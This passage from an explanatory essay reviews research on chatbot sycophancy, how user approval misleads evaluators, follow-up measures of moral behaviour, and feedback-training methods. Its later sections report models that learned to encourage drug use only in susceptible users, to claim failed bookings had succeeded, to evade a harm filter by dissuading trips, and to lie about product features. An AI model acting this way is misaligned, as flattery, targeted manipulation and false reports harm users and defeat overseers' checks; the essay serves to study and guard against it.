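Asking users more specific questions about the adviser may not help much. Participants often called the flattering models "objective", "fair" or "honest", although these models were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. In the second experiment, people who saw the adviser as more objective were also more strongly affected by flattery. If the employee says the chatbot was balanced, she may only mean that it agreed with her calmly.

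Low ratings don't show that users are less influenced, either. When people believed an AI had written the replies, they trusted them less and rated them lower, but flattery changed their judgements just as much. Similarly, *A moral Turing test* found that people agreed more with moral justifications they believed were human, whoever had written them. A tester who saw approval fall after adding an "AI-generated" label might wrongly conclude that users had become more careful.

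### Approval in real conversations

An experiment can show what flattery does, but not how often people let a chatbot make moral judgements for them in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025.

They count a value judgement as inauthentic if it doesn't fit the person's own values, meaning lasting principles rather than passing preferences. In their example, someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She knows the facts and cares about the forest, but a conversation with an AI pressures her, without her noticing, into putting economic needs first. Her new judgement would be inauthentic even if many sensible people shared it. Equally, someone who cared most about local jobs could be led to an inauthentic judgement in favour of the forest.

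A consistent bigot could meet this standard, but it still matters in the employee's case. If she values loyalty to colleagues above all else, but finds after an evening with the chatbot that she has condemned one of them as "toxic", a tester should want to know how that happened.

Researchers can't tell a person's deeper values from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for distortion. A Claude model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger Claude model rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. For value judgements, "none" means that the chatbot helped users clarify their own values and offered several perspectives. A conversation is "moderate" if the user regularly treats the chatbot as the judge of right and wrong, such as by asking it whether she is a good person. It is "severe" if she systematically leaves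 moral judgements to the chatbot, as in "I only trust your ethical guidance". The employee's single question about her manager would probably count as mild at most.

Anthropic, whose researchers led the study, puts the rate of severe cases for value judgements at roughly 1 in 2,100 conversations. Mild cases occurred in about 1 in 70. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the scale with a hypothetical chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. At that volume, about 48,000 conversations a day would be severe cases.

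In the moderate and severe cases, the chatbot most often passed judgement on somebody's character, for example by calling a partner "narcissistic" or "manipulative". Nearly all of these users had asked for a moral verdict, and they rarely disagreed with the one they got. Complaints are therefore unlikely to reveal such cases, because people seldom complain about receiving what they asked for.

In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, users also gave more thumbs-up than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. When the transcript contained signs that harm had actually occurred, approval was well below average for value judgements and actions, but still above average for false beliefs. Users who had come to believe in a conspiracy, and seemed to have acted on it, mostly kept believing it and rated the conversation well.

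The evidence that people recognise bad moral influence once they have acted on it is weaker than it looks, because one of the main signs of harm was the user saying that they regretted what they had done. People who write "you made me do stupid things" will naturally give fewer thumbs-up. Those who acted against their values and never realised it wouldn't have shown up in this group.

The ratings have other limits. Users who rate their conversations may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a less directive reply. Conversations with a potential for distortion might also be more helpful in other ways, for example because they deal with something the user cares about. However, Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across topics, which makes topic a less likely explanation.

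The more basic limit is that potential harm may not become actual harm. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a patient's reliance on a doctor, which creates a risk of harm but usually turns out well. They found no demonstrable case of a distorted value judgement in their main sample. They say this proves little, because users may regret a judgement without saying so or take years to notice the distortion, and the researchers saw each conversation in isolation. They therefore think their figures for actual harm are probably too low.

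The figure for severe potential could be too high or too low. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but a "moderate" case rated "severe", or the reverse, would still be within one level. Severe ratings are so rare that if the model wrongly gave one to just 1 in every 4,200 conversations, half of the reported cases would be false alarms. The rate of 1 in 2,100 is best read as a rough estimate of how often people hand over their moral judgement, not as a count of people the chatbot harmed.

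### Self-reports that are still useful

A tester should still ask people about their experience, since only the employee can report what she wanted or how she now feels about what she did. But the tester should ask at a better time, ask about something more specific than satisfaction, and ask other people as well.

A delayed rating is more informative than an immediate one if the person has learned something in the meantime. The employee could rate the advice on the day and again a month later, after hearing the manager's explanation or seeing how the relative took her apology. Waiting isn't enough by itself, since the users with false beliefs in the Claude data still approved after acting on those beliefs. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) also gives reason for caution. After repeated discussions of personal dilemmas, its participants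 were nearly as likely to take a personal problem to a sycophantic AI as to close friends and family. Given a choice of AI systems, most picked the sycophantic one because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because its advice was better.

The second rating should therefore come with a specific question, such as "What did the chatbot leave out that you now think mattered?" A tester can learn far more from an answer like "it never asked who else had applied" than from a drop from six to five on a satisfaction scale.

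Regret is good evidence that something went wrong, especially when a person says that a message didn't sound like her or that she ignored her own doubts. Testers should contact everyone who took part rather than rely on people to return to the chatbot and report their regrets. They should also ask about things people failed to do. If flattery persuades an employee not to apologise, nothing dramatic happens, and she may never connect a cooler working relationship with the conversation.

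Regret can also follow a good decision. Someone who rightly reports a manager's favouritism and loses friends over it may wish she had kept quiet. The tester could ask whether she thinks she judged wrongly or only that the decision turned out badly. The people whom a chatbot misled most thoroughly will have no regrets, so an absence of regret is weak evidence of good judgement.

The biggest gap is that Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked participants what they thought of their quarrels but did not ask the people on the other side. A follow-up could ask those people to read the letters, without knowing which chatbot the writer had used, and judge whether the writer described the quarrel fairly and took responsibility where they should. Both sides would need to consent, and the study should exclude quarrels involving abuse or threats, where contacting the other person could be dangerous.

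The other side has its own interests, so the manager would probably give top marks to a chatbot that talked the employee out of complaining. It would be better to ask him whether he recognises her account of his reasons, which he can do even if he thinks her conclusion is wrong. The tester could ask the relative and the other candidates the same question, and have someone with no stake in the dispute hear both sides and judge the employee's account too. If she approves of the chatbot's advice but none of them recognises the situation she describes, her approval shouldn't count for much.

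## Checking behaviour and unaided judgement afterwards

The people around the employee also see what she does, which may not match what she writes in a test. She could explain conflicts of interest correctly on Monday and recommend her cousin for a job on Thursday. She might not notice that the two cases are alike, or she might notice but fear her aunt's anger if she doesn't help the cousin. She might also be busy when the referral form arrives and fill it in the way everyone else does. A written test removes these obstacles because it points out the moral problem, gives her time to think and has no consequences for her whatever she answers.

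### What an ethics class changed

Ethics teaching is a useful human comparison because it also tries to change people through argument and discussion. For *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes into two groups. One group read an article arguing that it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat, and discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. The other group did the same with an article about giving to charity. Each group could also watch a video on its topic.

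Two of the three researchers, Cokelet and Singer, expected the first group to buy less meat. The third, Schwitzgebel, expected no detectable change, because philosophy professors condemn meat-eating far more often than other professors do but report eating about as much of it.

Schwitzgebel was wrong. About a week after the discussions, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained campus card receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, a cut-off meant to exclude snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

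Kumar and May cite this experiment as evidence that arguments affect conduct, but the effect appeared only in the card receipts. Schwitzgebel and colleagues had also given every student a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant. Only a third of the students used their vouchers, and in both groups 10% of those who did bought a vegetarian or vegan meal. With so few vouchers used, this measure could easily have missed a change of a few percentage points. A tester who relied on the vouchers alone would have concluded that the class had no effect on behaviour.

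The study had some weaknesses. Assignment to the groups was only partly random, and the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions had volunteered for the topic and were all vegetarians. The researchers hadn't registered a plan for analysing the receipts, because they didn't know in advance what the data would look like.

A follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), dealt with some of this. This time the researchers registered the main analyses, and most of the teaching assistants ate meat. All 730 philosophy students studied the article against eating meat, and the researchers compared their purchases with those of 226 students who weren't taking the classes. Meat fell from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases among the philosophy students and barely changed in the comparison group (52% to 53%). The decline was similar for students whose teaching assistants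 weren't vegetarians.

Only 113 of the philosophy students had usable receipts, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and it is unclear how much of it came from argument. Half of the students watched a film with graphic footage from factory farms before their discussion. Among these students, meat fell from 51% to 37% of larger purchases. Among those who only read and discussed, the share fell from 50% to 47%, which could easily be chance. When the researchers included small purchases, the decline without the film was just statistically significant (30% to 25%, p = .047).

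The follow-up also found that students' questionnaire answers were only a limited guide to what they bought. After the class, some students agreed to eat factory-farmed meat at most once a week, or not at all, for at least a month. Meat still featured in 32% of their larger purchases, compared with 47% for students who hadn't agreed. A tester who had only the questionnaire would have expected a much bigger difference.

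Nobody knows how long such changes usually last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a similar experiment in economics classes at another Californian college, where students heard about the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of their purchases but returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the academic year.

Some arguments may not persuade people even briefly. In the 2020 study, the charity group read Singer's argument that people should give to effective charities instead of spending on luxuries. Afterwards they were slightly less inclined than the meat group to say they would avoid expensive luxuries. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the students may have resented the challenge, or realised how much they would have to give up.

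### Dividing a £97 prize

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which people made a real decision about charity. The researchers entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some discussed it by text with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Of the 572 participants, 423 made the decision and the rest served as advisers. The researchers truthfully told everyone whether they would be talking to a person or an AI, but only 64% of those with a human adviser believed that they had talked to a person. The results for gifts were the same among those who did believe it.

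| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Another person | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gift | £25.8 | £28.3 | £30.4 |
| Adviser affirmed what the person planned to do | 87% | 47% | – |
| Adviser suggested an amount | 64% | 33% | – |
| Average amount suggested | £36.7 | £35.9 | – |
| Average words written by the adviser | 525 | 65 | – |

None of the differences between the average gifts was statistically significant. People nevertheless rated the AI as more rational (d = 0.98) and more trustworthy (d = 0.92) than the human advisers, and its advice as more convincing (d = 0.91).

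One likely reason such a well-regarded adviser changed so little is that it mostly went along with people's plans. The AI affirmed what the person intended to do in 87% of its conversations, either openly or by building its advice on the plan, compared with 47% for the human advisers. It never challenged a plan outright, and the human advisers did so only 3% of the time. The human advisers were ordinary participants with instructions similar to the AI's, so the gap in affirmation can't be due to the argumentative habits of Reddit users, a common objection to the earlier comparison by Cheng, Lee and colleagues.

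Maier and colleagues gave the model the donation decision directly 20 times, and each time it gave the whole £97 to charity. In conversations with users, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.7. They conclude that it had accommodated each user's perspective.

Anyone who chooses a chatbot by asking about its values may not learn how it behaves in use. A company might ask a model whether managers should promote their relatives and get a clear no. The same model might then help a manager write the announcement after he has chosen to promote his nephew.

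The paper's full title says that neither kind of advice changes behaviour, but the data can't establish that. People who talked to the AI gave £4.6 less on average than people with no adviser. Judging from the published statistics, the true difference could plausibly be anything from about £10 less to £1 more. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about £8 or more, which is over a quarter of the average gift without advice. Detecting a true difference of £4.6 as reliably would take about 420 people per group, but these groups had between 129 and 150.

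The comparison between the AI and human advisers is more precise because people in both groups named a provisional amount before the conversation, which the researchers could take into account. By the same kind of estimate, they could probably have detected a difference of about £4, and they found none. But people without an adviser never named a provisional amount, and naming one may have made the others reluctant to change it, whatever their adviser said.

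An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Of the five people who changed their gift by more than £50 after talking to an adviser, one raised it by £72 and four cut theirs. A larger gift wouldn't necessarily have been a better decision, since someone in debt may have good reason to keep the money.

The instructions to ChatGPT only described the decision and told it to stay on topic. A chatbot designed to question people might have affected their gifts more. The researchers also reported no later measurement that could have detected a delayed effect.

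### Following advice about life and about lying

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal question said they had followed the AI's advice. The rate stayed above 60% even for advice with serious consequences.

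But 59.5% of the control group also said they had followed the AI's advice, so discussing a personal question added about 16 percentage points. All of these figures are self-reported. People can also follow advice without changing their behaviour. If someone in the lottery experiment planned to give £30, heard that £30 was a thoughtful amount and then gave £30, she could truthfully say she had followed the advice.

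Following the advice brought no clear benefit. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal question felt slightly worse than the control group. By the follow-up, the two groups' well-being was about the same. People who said they had followed the advice reported larger gains in well-being than those who hadn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who were already motivated to change their lives may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

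Well-being is a poor measure of moral improvement in any case, since the right decision can make for an awkward week.

An older experiment found that AI advice could make people's conduct worse. For *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), 1,817 people rolled a die in private and reported the result. The researchers paid a randomly chosen tenth of them £0.50 for each point reported. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but honest reports should average 3.5, so the researchers could estimate how much a group cheated by how far its average exceeded that.

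People who got no advice reported an average of 4.0, as did those who read AI-written advice encouraging honesty. Those who read AI-written advice encouraging them to lie reported 4.6. Advice written by people had much the same effects, and telling participants whether a person or an AI had written it made no difference. The AI was GPT-J, a far weaker model than today's chatbots, so the result doesn't depend on exceptional persuasiveness. Leib and colleagues suggest that advice can give people an excuse for something they already want to do. Those who read the advice to lie also thought that exaggerating was more common and more acceptable.

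It is less certain that honest advice is useless. Without advice, the average was only half a point above the honest level, so there was little cheating to prevent. The margin of error is wide enough that the honest advice could have prevented slightly more than half of that cheating.

The die task has one advantage over the lottery as a measure of improvement. Almost everyone agrees that lying for money is worse than telling the truth, whereas people can reasonably disagree about how much of a prize someone should give away.

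### Losing or gaining the skill

The employee might behave better while she has a good chatbot to consult, but judge worse than before when she has to decide alone. In *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, Green defines moral deskilling as losing skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. He credits the idea to the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who developed it in 2015.

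Vallor starts with how automation made much of the craft of machinists and other skilled workers less valuable in the twentieth century. She argues that practical wisdom and good character depend on moral skills, which people develop by dealing with many real situations. If machines deal with these situations for them, people get less practice, and their skills may weaken or never develop.

Suppose a chatbot points out the conflict of interest when the employee asks about her manager, and does the same in the next twenty cases she brings to it. She may make good decisions without ever learning to spot a conflict of interest herself. She might then miss an obvious one in a meeting, when she has no time to consult the chatbot. She would also find it hard to notice when the chatbot had overlooked something.

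One reply is that a chatbot can provide practice as well as take it away. Lara's Socratic assistant would make the employee answer first and then defend her answer, so she would get practice from all twenty cases. Without a chatbot, she might have complained about the promotion for a day and then forgotten it, learning very little. Vallor accepts that technology can strengthen moral skills, but worries that market and cultural forces don't currently favour the technologies that would do so.

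The way people use chatbots now gives her some support, since most of the users whose conversations Cheng and colleagues classified just asked for the answer. But the two sides make different predictions about how well people judge by themselves after months of using a chatbot. A trial could measure this by giving one group a chatbot that delivers verdicts, another a chatbot that asks questions, and a third no chatbot. Everyone would then judge new cases without help.

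The third group matters because ordinary experience might improve people's judgement over the same months. If it does, chatbot users whose unaided scores stay the same would have missed that improvement. The tester should also score each chatbot group with its chatbot switched on. Higher scores with the chatbot and unchanged scores without it would mean that the chatbot helps people while they use it but doesn't teach them to judge better on their own.

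### Access to AI and "I don't know"

Judging well includes recognising when one doesn't know enough to judge. The employee's best first reaction to the promotion may be to withhold judgement on whether it was wrong until she finds out who else applied.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants tried to answer six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some had access to advice from an AI, which the researchers had arranged to be wrong nearly every time.

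In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. In the replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. In another experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, people declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI.

When nobody was paid for accuracy, people with access to AI answered 9% of the questions correctly, compared with 28% for those without it. Some people with AI must have accepted its wrong answers in place of right ones they already had or could have worked out. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with AI averaged 76 on a 100-point scale, compared with 30 for those without it.

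When a correct answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one cost 10 cents, people asked the AI for advice less often and got more answers right. But they still declined only 2% to 8% of the questions when they had access to AI, compared with 21% to 41% when they didn't. In the experiment that measured confidence, the averages imply that people with AI lost about 6 cents per question and people without it lost about 1 cent, so both groups would have done better to decline every question.

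Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible reliance on a good tool, because the tool was bad. But the participants didn't know that. When money was at stake, people with AI were 74% confident on average. Someone that sure of an answer should give it, since she can expect to gain about 5 cents. Her mistake would be trusting the AI so much. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough, but people may instead have kept the same threshold and wrongly believed they had reached it.

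The finding resembles what Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender", in which people let an AI's answer override their own judgement. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, people in Shaw and Nave's experiments who consulted an AI that made mistakes became less accurate but more confident, and paying them for accuracy did not eliminate the problem. But Landes and colleagues found that absurd reasons made their AI's moral advice less persuasive, so people don't accept everything an AI says.

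These experiments used film trivia, which is very different from moral judgement. The AI was available throughout, so they don't test whether people lose any skill. They also don't show what happens when the AI is usually right. Other models, including GPT-5.5, often got most of the questions right, so people using a better model might lose much less accuracy, though they might still get used to having an answer to everything.

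A moral version of the experiment would be easy to build. Half of the cases would leave out a decisive fact, such as whether a stronger candidate had wanted the job, and half would include it. Participants could either give a verdict or say "I can't tell yet" and name what they needed to know. They would judge some cases with the chatbot and others, weeks later, without it. The tester should give credit for withholding a verdict only when the fact is missing, because otherwise someone who never gave a verdict would get a high score.

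### A schedule for follow-up

A tester could check conduct and unaided judgement at three points:

- **On the day of the last conversation, a choice with a real cost.** Each participant brings a friend, and has to decide whether the friend or a stranger gets a £50 job. Both have submitted a sample of work, and the stranger's is clearly better. The fair choice costs the friend £50. The instructions don't mention ethics or the conversations.
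- **After six to eight weeks, a test without the chatbot.** The participant judges unfamiliar cases in a supervised room, where she can't consult any other AI system. Some of the cases leave out a decisive fact.
- **After about three months, a report from someone affected.** A colleague, whom the tester chose before the conversations began, describes what the participant has actually done. The colleague doesn't know which group she was in.

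The job closely matches nepotism, but one yes-or-no choice per person gives the tester very little information. The tester would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in favouritism from 52% to 45%, which is about the size of the change in meat purchases in the 2020 study. Schwitzgebel and colleagues could detect that change with 495 students because each made many purchases. The tester could offer several smaller choices, but participants might then guess what the study was about.

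Participants may behave better than usual if they know that someone is watching how fair they are. The Riverside students didn't know that anyone would examine their food purchases, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues acknowledge that this raises ethical concerns about consent and privacy. It would be fairer for researchers to get everyone's consent at the start to record some of their later choices, without saying which, and to explain everything at the end.

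The colleague should answer questions about particular events instead of rating the participant's character. "Did she ask for your side before she complained?" is much better than "Is she fair?", because the answer to the second will depend on whether the colleague is a friend or a rival. The colleague should also answer the same questions before the conversations begin, so that the tester can look for a change. Some colleagues will have seen nothing relevant in three months, so they need an option to say that.

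The three results may well conflict. If the employee does well on the unaided test but still gives the job to her friend, she has probably learned to judge better without becoming more willing to make sacrifices to act on her judgement, and more conversations about what is right may not help. If she makes the fair choice on the day but does no better than the comparison group two months later, the conversation may have worked mainly as a reminder. Reminders can still be valuable just before a decision, such as when she is about to fill in a referral form for her cousin.

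## Training a system on feedback without rewarding manipulation

Follow-up tests can show whether a finished chatbot helped the employee, but its developer has to decide much earlier what to reward during training. Rewarding the employee's approval would favour flattery, which users tend to rate highly. The other options are meant to get better information from people, but a chatbot can still score well under each without helping anyone.

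### How a small preference becomes a habit

A preference model gives each reply a score, r. Lambert gives the standard formula for turning two scores into a prediction about which reply a rater would choose:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. Developers fit the scores to the raters' choices, so if 71 out of 100 raters chose A, the gap would be about 0.9.

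Suppose the employee asks whether she was out of line to mock the manager's relative. One possible reply flatters her and another challenges her. These invented scores show how the result can depend on when people rate the replies:

| | Rated at once | Rated a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering reply | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Challenging reply | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Probability that the flattering reply wins | 0.71 | 0.21 |

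The next stage adjusts the chatbot to make this quantity as large as possible:

average score − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the chatbot's probabilities of giving various replies differ from the starting model's. The smaller β is, the further training can move the chatbot from the starting model to raise its scores.

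In theory, the best solution multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. If the starting model gave the two replies equally often and β were 0.3, the chatbot would flatter the employee 95% of the time after training on the immediate scores and about 1% of the time after training on the delayed ones. A starting model that flattered her 10% of the time would end up doing so 69% of the time after training on the immediate scores. The 29 raters in 100 who preferred the challenge have almost no influence on the result. The penalty for drifting limits how far the chatbot moves from the starting model, but it can't correct the raters' preference for flattery.

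Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that light training on human feedback makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs whenever agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. They tested this on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored them all with publicly available preference models. Agreeing replies scored higher on 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger batch produced more agreement, and on the rest it produced less.

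The preference models therefore favoured the truth more often than not, at least about facts. They could well do worse on moral questions, because raters can't look up whether the employee was out of line the way they can look up a fact, but Shapira and colleagues didn't measure that.

### When the system can change the standard

The formula treats a reply's score as fixed, but the score depends on the rater's beliefs, mood and values at the time, and the chatbot may have changed these. Delayed scores may therefore not be as easy an improvement as they look.

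*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models changing preferences by giving a person a different scoring function for each state of mind. In its main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man, Bob. He hates the first one, which scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, so each later one scores +100, and the total after three rounds is +100. A system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him, although he did not originally want to see such material.

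The same thing could spoil the employee's delayed rating, because the chatbot can change her standards during the month she has to reflect. If a month of flattering conversations persuaded her that mocking people who got their jobs unfairly is a form of courage, she might give the flattering reply 4.8 instead of 3.0. It would then beat the challenging reply with a probability of 0.62.

Training on feedback from a longer period discourages some kinds of influence but encourages others. Carroll and colleagues describe a user who enjoys clickbait now but trusts the site less later. A system trained only on the first click would keep serving clickbait, while one trained on a longer period would learn to avoid it. In Bob's case, training on a longer period would reward the system for converting him to conspiracy theories. Similarly, a longer period would discourage flattery that people come to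 regret, but would encourage flattery that changes what they admire.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing standards should count. Counting only the original standards would leave the person no room to improve on them, and it wouldn't always prevent the system from influencing the person. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

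Judging the system by her final standards gives it a strong incentive to shape them. A third rule uses the standards she would have had if the system had never existed, which excludes anything she learned from it. The most cautious rule allows only conduct that every possible version of her would prefer to having no system, and sometimes that leaves only doing nothing.

All eight rules either reward some undesirable influence or are too cautious to be much use. Carroll and colleagues remain fairly optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose standards count. The practical lesson for developers is to avoid relying on a single group of raters at a single time, since raters with different weaknesses can at least expose a problem by disagreeing.

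### Models that found the susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that this danger could arise in practice, at least with simulated users. The researchers repeatedly trained small models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

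In one set of conversations, users described a temptation such as taking drugs, and some rated the chatbot higher if it encouraged them. When only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background details and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. In another set, a technical error prevented the chatbot from completing a booking, and it learned to tell users that the booking had gone through.

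Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce manipulation, even when it made up three-quarters of the data, though it improved the models' scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but the booking chatbot switched from lying to talking people out of their trips, which the second model was less likely to detect.

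These were weak models by today's standards, and the users' reactions came from prompts the researchers wrote. Real users may rarely reward bad advice so reliably. But Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300 Claude conversations, and these conversations had more potential to distort people's beliefs, values or actions.

The clearest real case came six months after the study, in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in the company's standard tests and in a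 trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users liked it. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a failure in a chatbot trained to earn "love" reactions, which people tended to give as they were ending a conversation. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes said goodbye at every turn.

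Neither case shows a chatbot singling out susceptible people, so that finding, the most alarming from 2024, still rests on simulations. Both show that training on users' reactions can produce behaviour nobody intended. The GPT-4o case also shows that a company can miss such behaviour if it checks the system using more of the same kind of reactions.

### Rating after the consequences

One remedy is to show raters the outcome of a conversation before they rate it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, a language model simulates the outcome, and the rater then judges the conversation. The outcomes are simulated because letting real people suffer the results of bad advice would be slow and unethical.

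Liang and colleagues mainly tested this on shopping. A customer might need a television with an 8K screen and have to ask the chatbot which models had one. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to say that televisions had 8K screens when they didn't. Hindsight training doesn't reward these false claims, because the simulated customer takes the television home and discovers the truth before rating the chatbot. The simulation can be somewhat inaccurate, as long as the chatbot's claims can't affect it.

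Two hundred people then shopped with the help of one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, which differed only in whether their training ratings were given before or after the simulated outcome.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
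| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The value of a decision was −1 for a product that did not meet the customer's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest product that met it. By this measure, customers of the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing, although their immediate ratings did not show this.

This is strong evidence that hindsight helps when the problem is a false expectation. If the chatbot tells the employee that complaining will be painless, a simulated outcome in which her team stops speaking to her would correct the chatbot's score.

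Whether a television has an 8K screen is a matter of fact, but anyone simulating the results of a complaint about nepotism has to choose which consequences to show. A simulation that showed the team's coldness afterwards but not the later candidates who got a fair chance would train the chatbot to advise against complaining. Raters may also mistake an unpleasant outcome for a wrong decision.

Liang and colleagues also assume in their mathematics that the user's preferences are fixed and that the chatbot affects only her predictions. Hindsight can't help with a chatbot that changes what she values, because she would approve of the outcome even when she saw it accurately, just as Bob would approve of having become a conspiracy theorist.

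### Telling the model who gave the feedback

Developers could also keep the unreliable ratings and label them. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, attach a description of the evaluator to each training example. After training, they tell the model that a strict, reliable evaluator is judging it, although training included no such evaluator. They hope the model will have learned how its answers should depend on the evaluator and will extend that pattern to the new one.

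In one of the two experiments, a model judged whether a user's answer to an easy sum was right. Rejecting a wrong answer always earned one point. Accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was, so flattery earned more than honesty with the more suggestible evaluators. Models trained without labels describing the evaluator's suggestibility accepted 47.9% of wrong answers. Models trained with accurate labels accepted 21.6% when the label described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all. Shuffling the labels during training removed the benefit, so the extra text alone didn't produce it.

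The average of 21.6% combines two different outcomes. Six of the nine training runs worked, and judging from the spread, those models accepted only about 10% of wrong answers. The other three failed, and their models probably still accepted more than 40%. A developer would have to test each run and discard the failures, which is easy for arithmetic but much harder for moral advice.

The other experiment trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked for unbiased writing. An automatic grader judged 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after ordinary training on the same articles. Labelling helped, but the original model, before training on the slanted articles, scored higher at 82.0%, though it also refused more requests.

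For moral advice, the labels describing raters would have to be true. It is easy to check that a rater has talked to the chatbot every day for a month, but harder to check that they can't be flattered. The model would also have to predict how an ideal moral judge would rate it, and that prediction would reflect whatever outlook prevails in its training text.

Another risk is that the model has learned to flatter people who want flattery. In the sums experiment, the trained models accepted more wrong answers when the label described a more suggestible evaluator, which is how the method is supposed to work. If the model could infer from the employee's messages that she was easily swayed, it might, regardless of the label, treat her the way Williams and colleagues' chatbot treated the susceptible 2% of its users, though Harris and colleagues didn't test this.

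### Raters the system has not influenced

A developer could collect ratings from people who don't use the chatbot instead of from its users. Williams and colleagues note that outside raters are harder to exploit, because the chatbot usually has no information about them and can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. This advantage disappears if the raters talk to the chatbot themselves.

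Shapira and colleagues expect outside raters to reduce sycophancy for another reason. A user with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer a reply that agrees with it, while an outside rater may not hold that belief. They call this a conjecture and haven't tested it. They also suggest that raters may favour a supportive reply out of kindness, even if they disagree with the user, and replacing users with outside raters wouldn't prevent that.

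Outside raters would see only the employee's account of the promotion, so they could share her mistake about the facts. With consent, a developer could show them the manager's account too. People who have never used a popular chatbot will also become harder to find, and may be unusual in other ways, so it would be better to recruit raters at random and pay them to stay off the system for some months.

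Outside raters stand in for the standards users would have had without the chatbot, so they have the weakness that Carroll and colleagues identify in that rule. If the chatbot taught its users something true and important about fairness, outsiders might mark it down for saying so. Outside raters are most useful for detecting change. A developer could have outsiders and regular users rate one fixed set of old replies every month. If the two groups agreed in January and differ in June, something has probably changed the users' standards. Someone would then have to find out whether the change came from a good argument or from flattery.

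### A model as its own judge

Many developers would rather use a model than human raters, who are slow and susceptible to flattery and influence. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tested whether a model could improve its moral judgement by rewarding its own best arguments.

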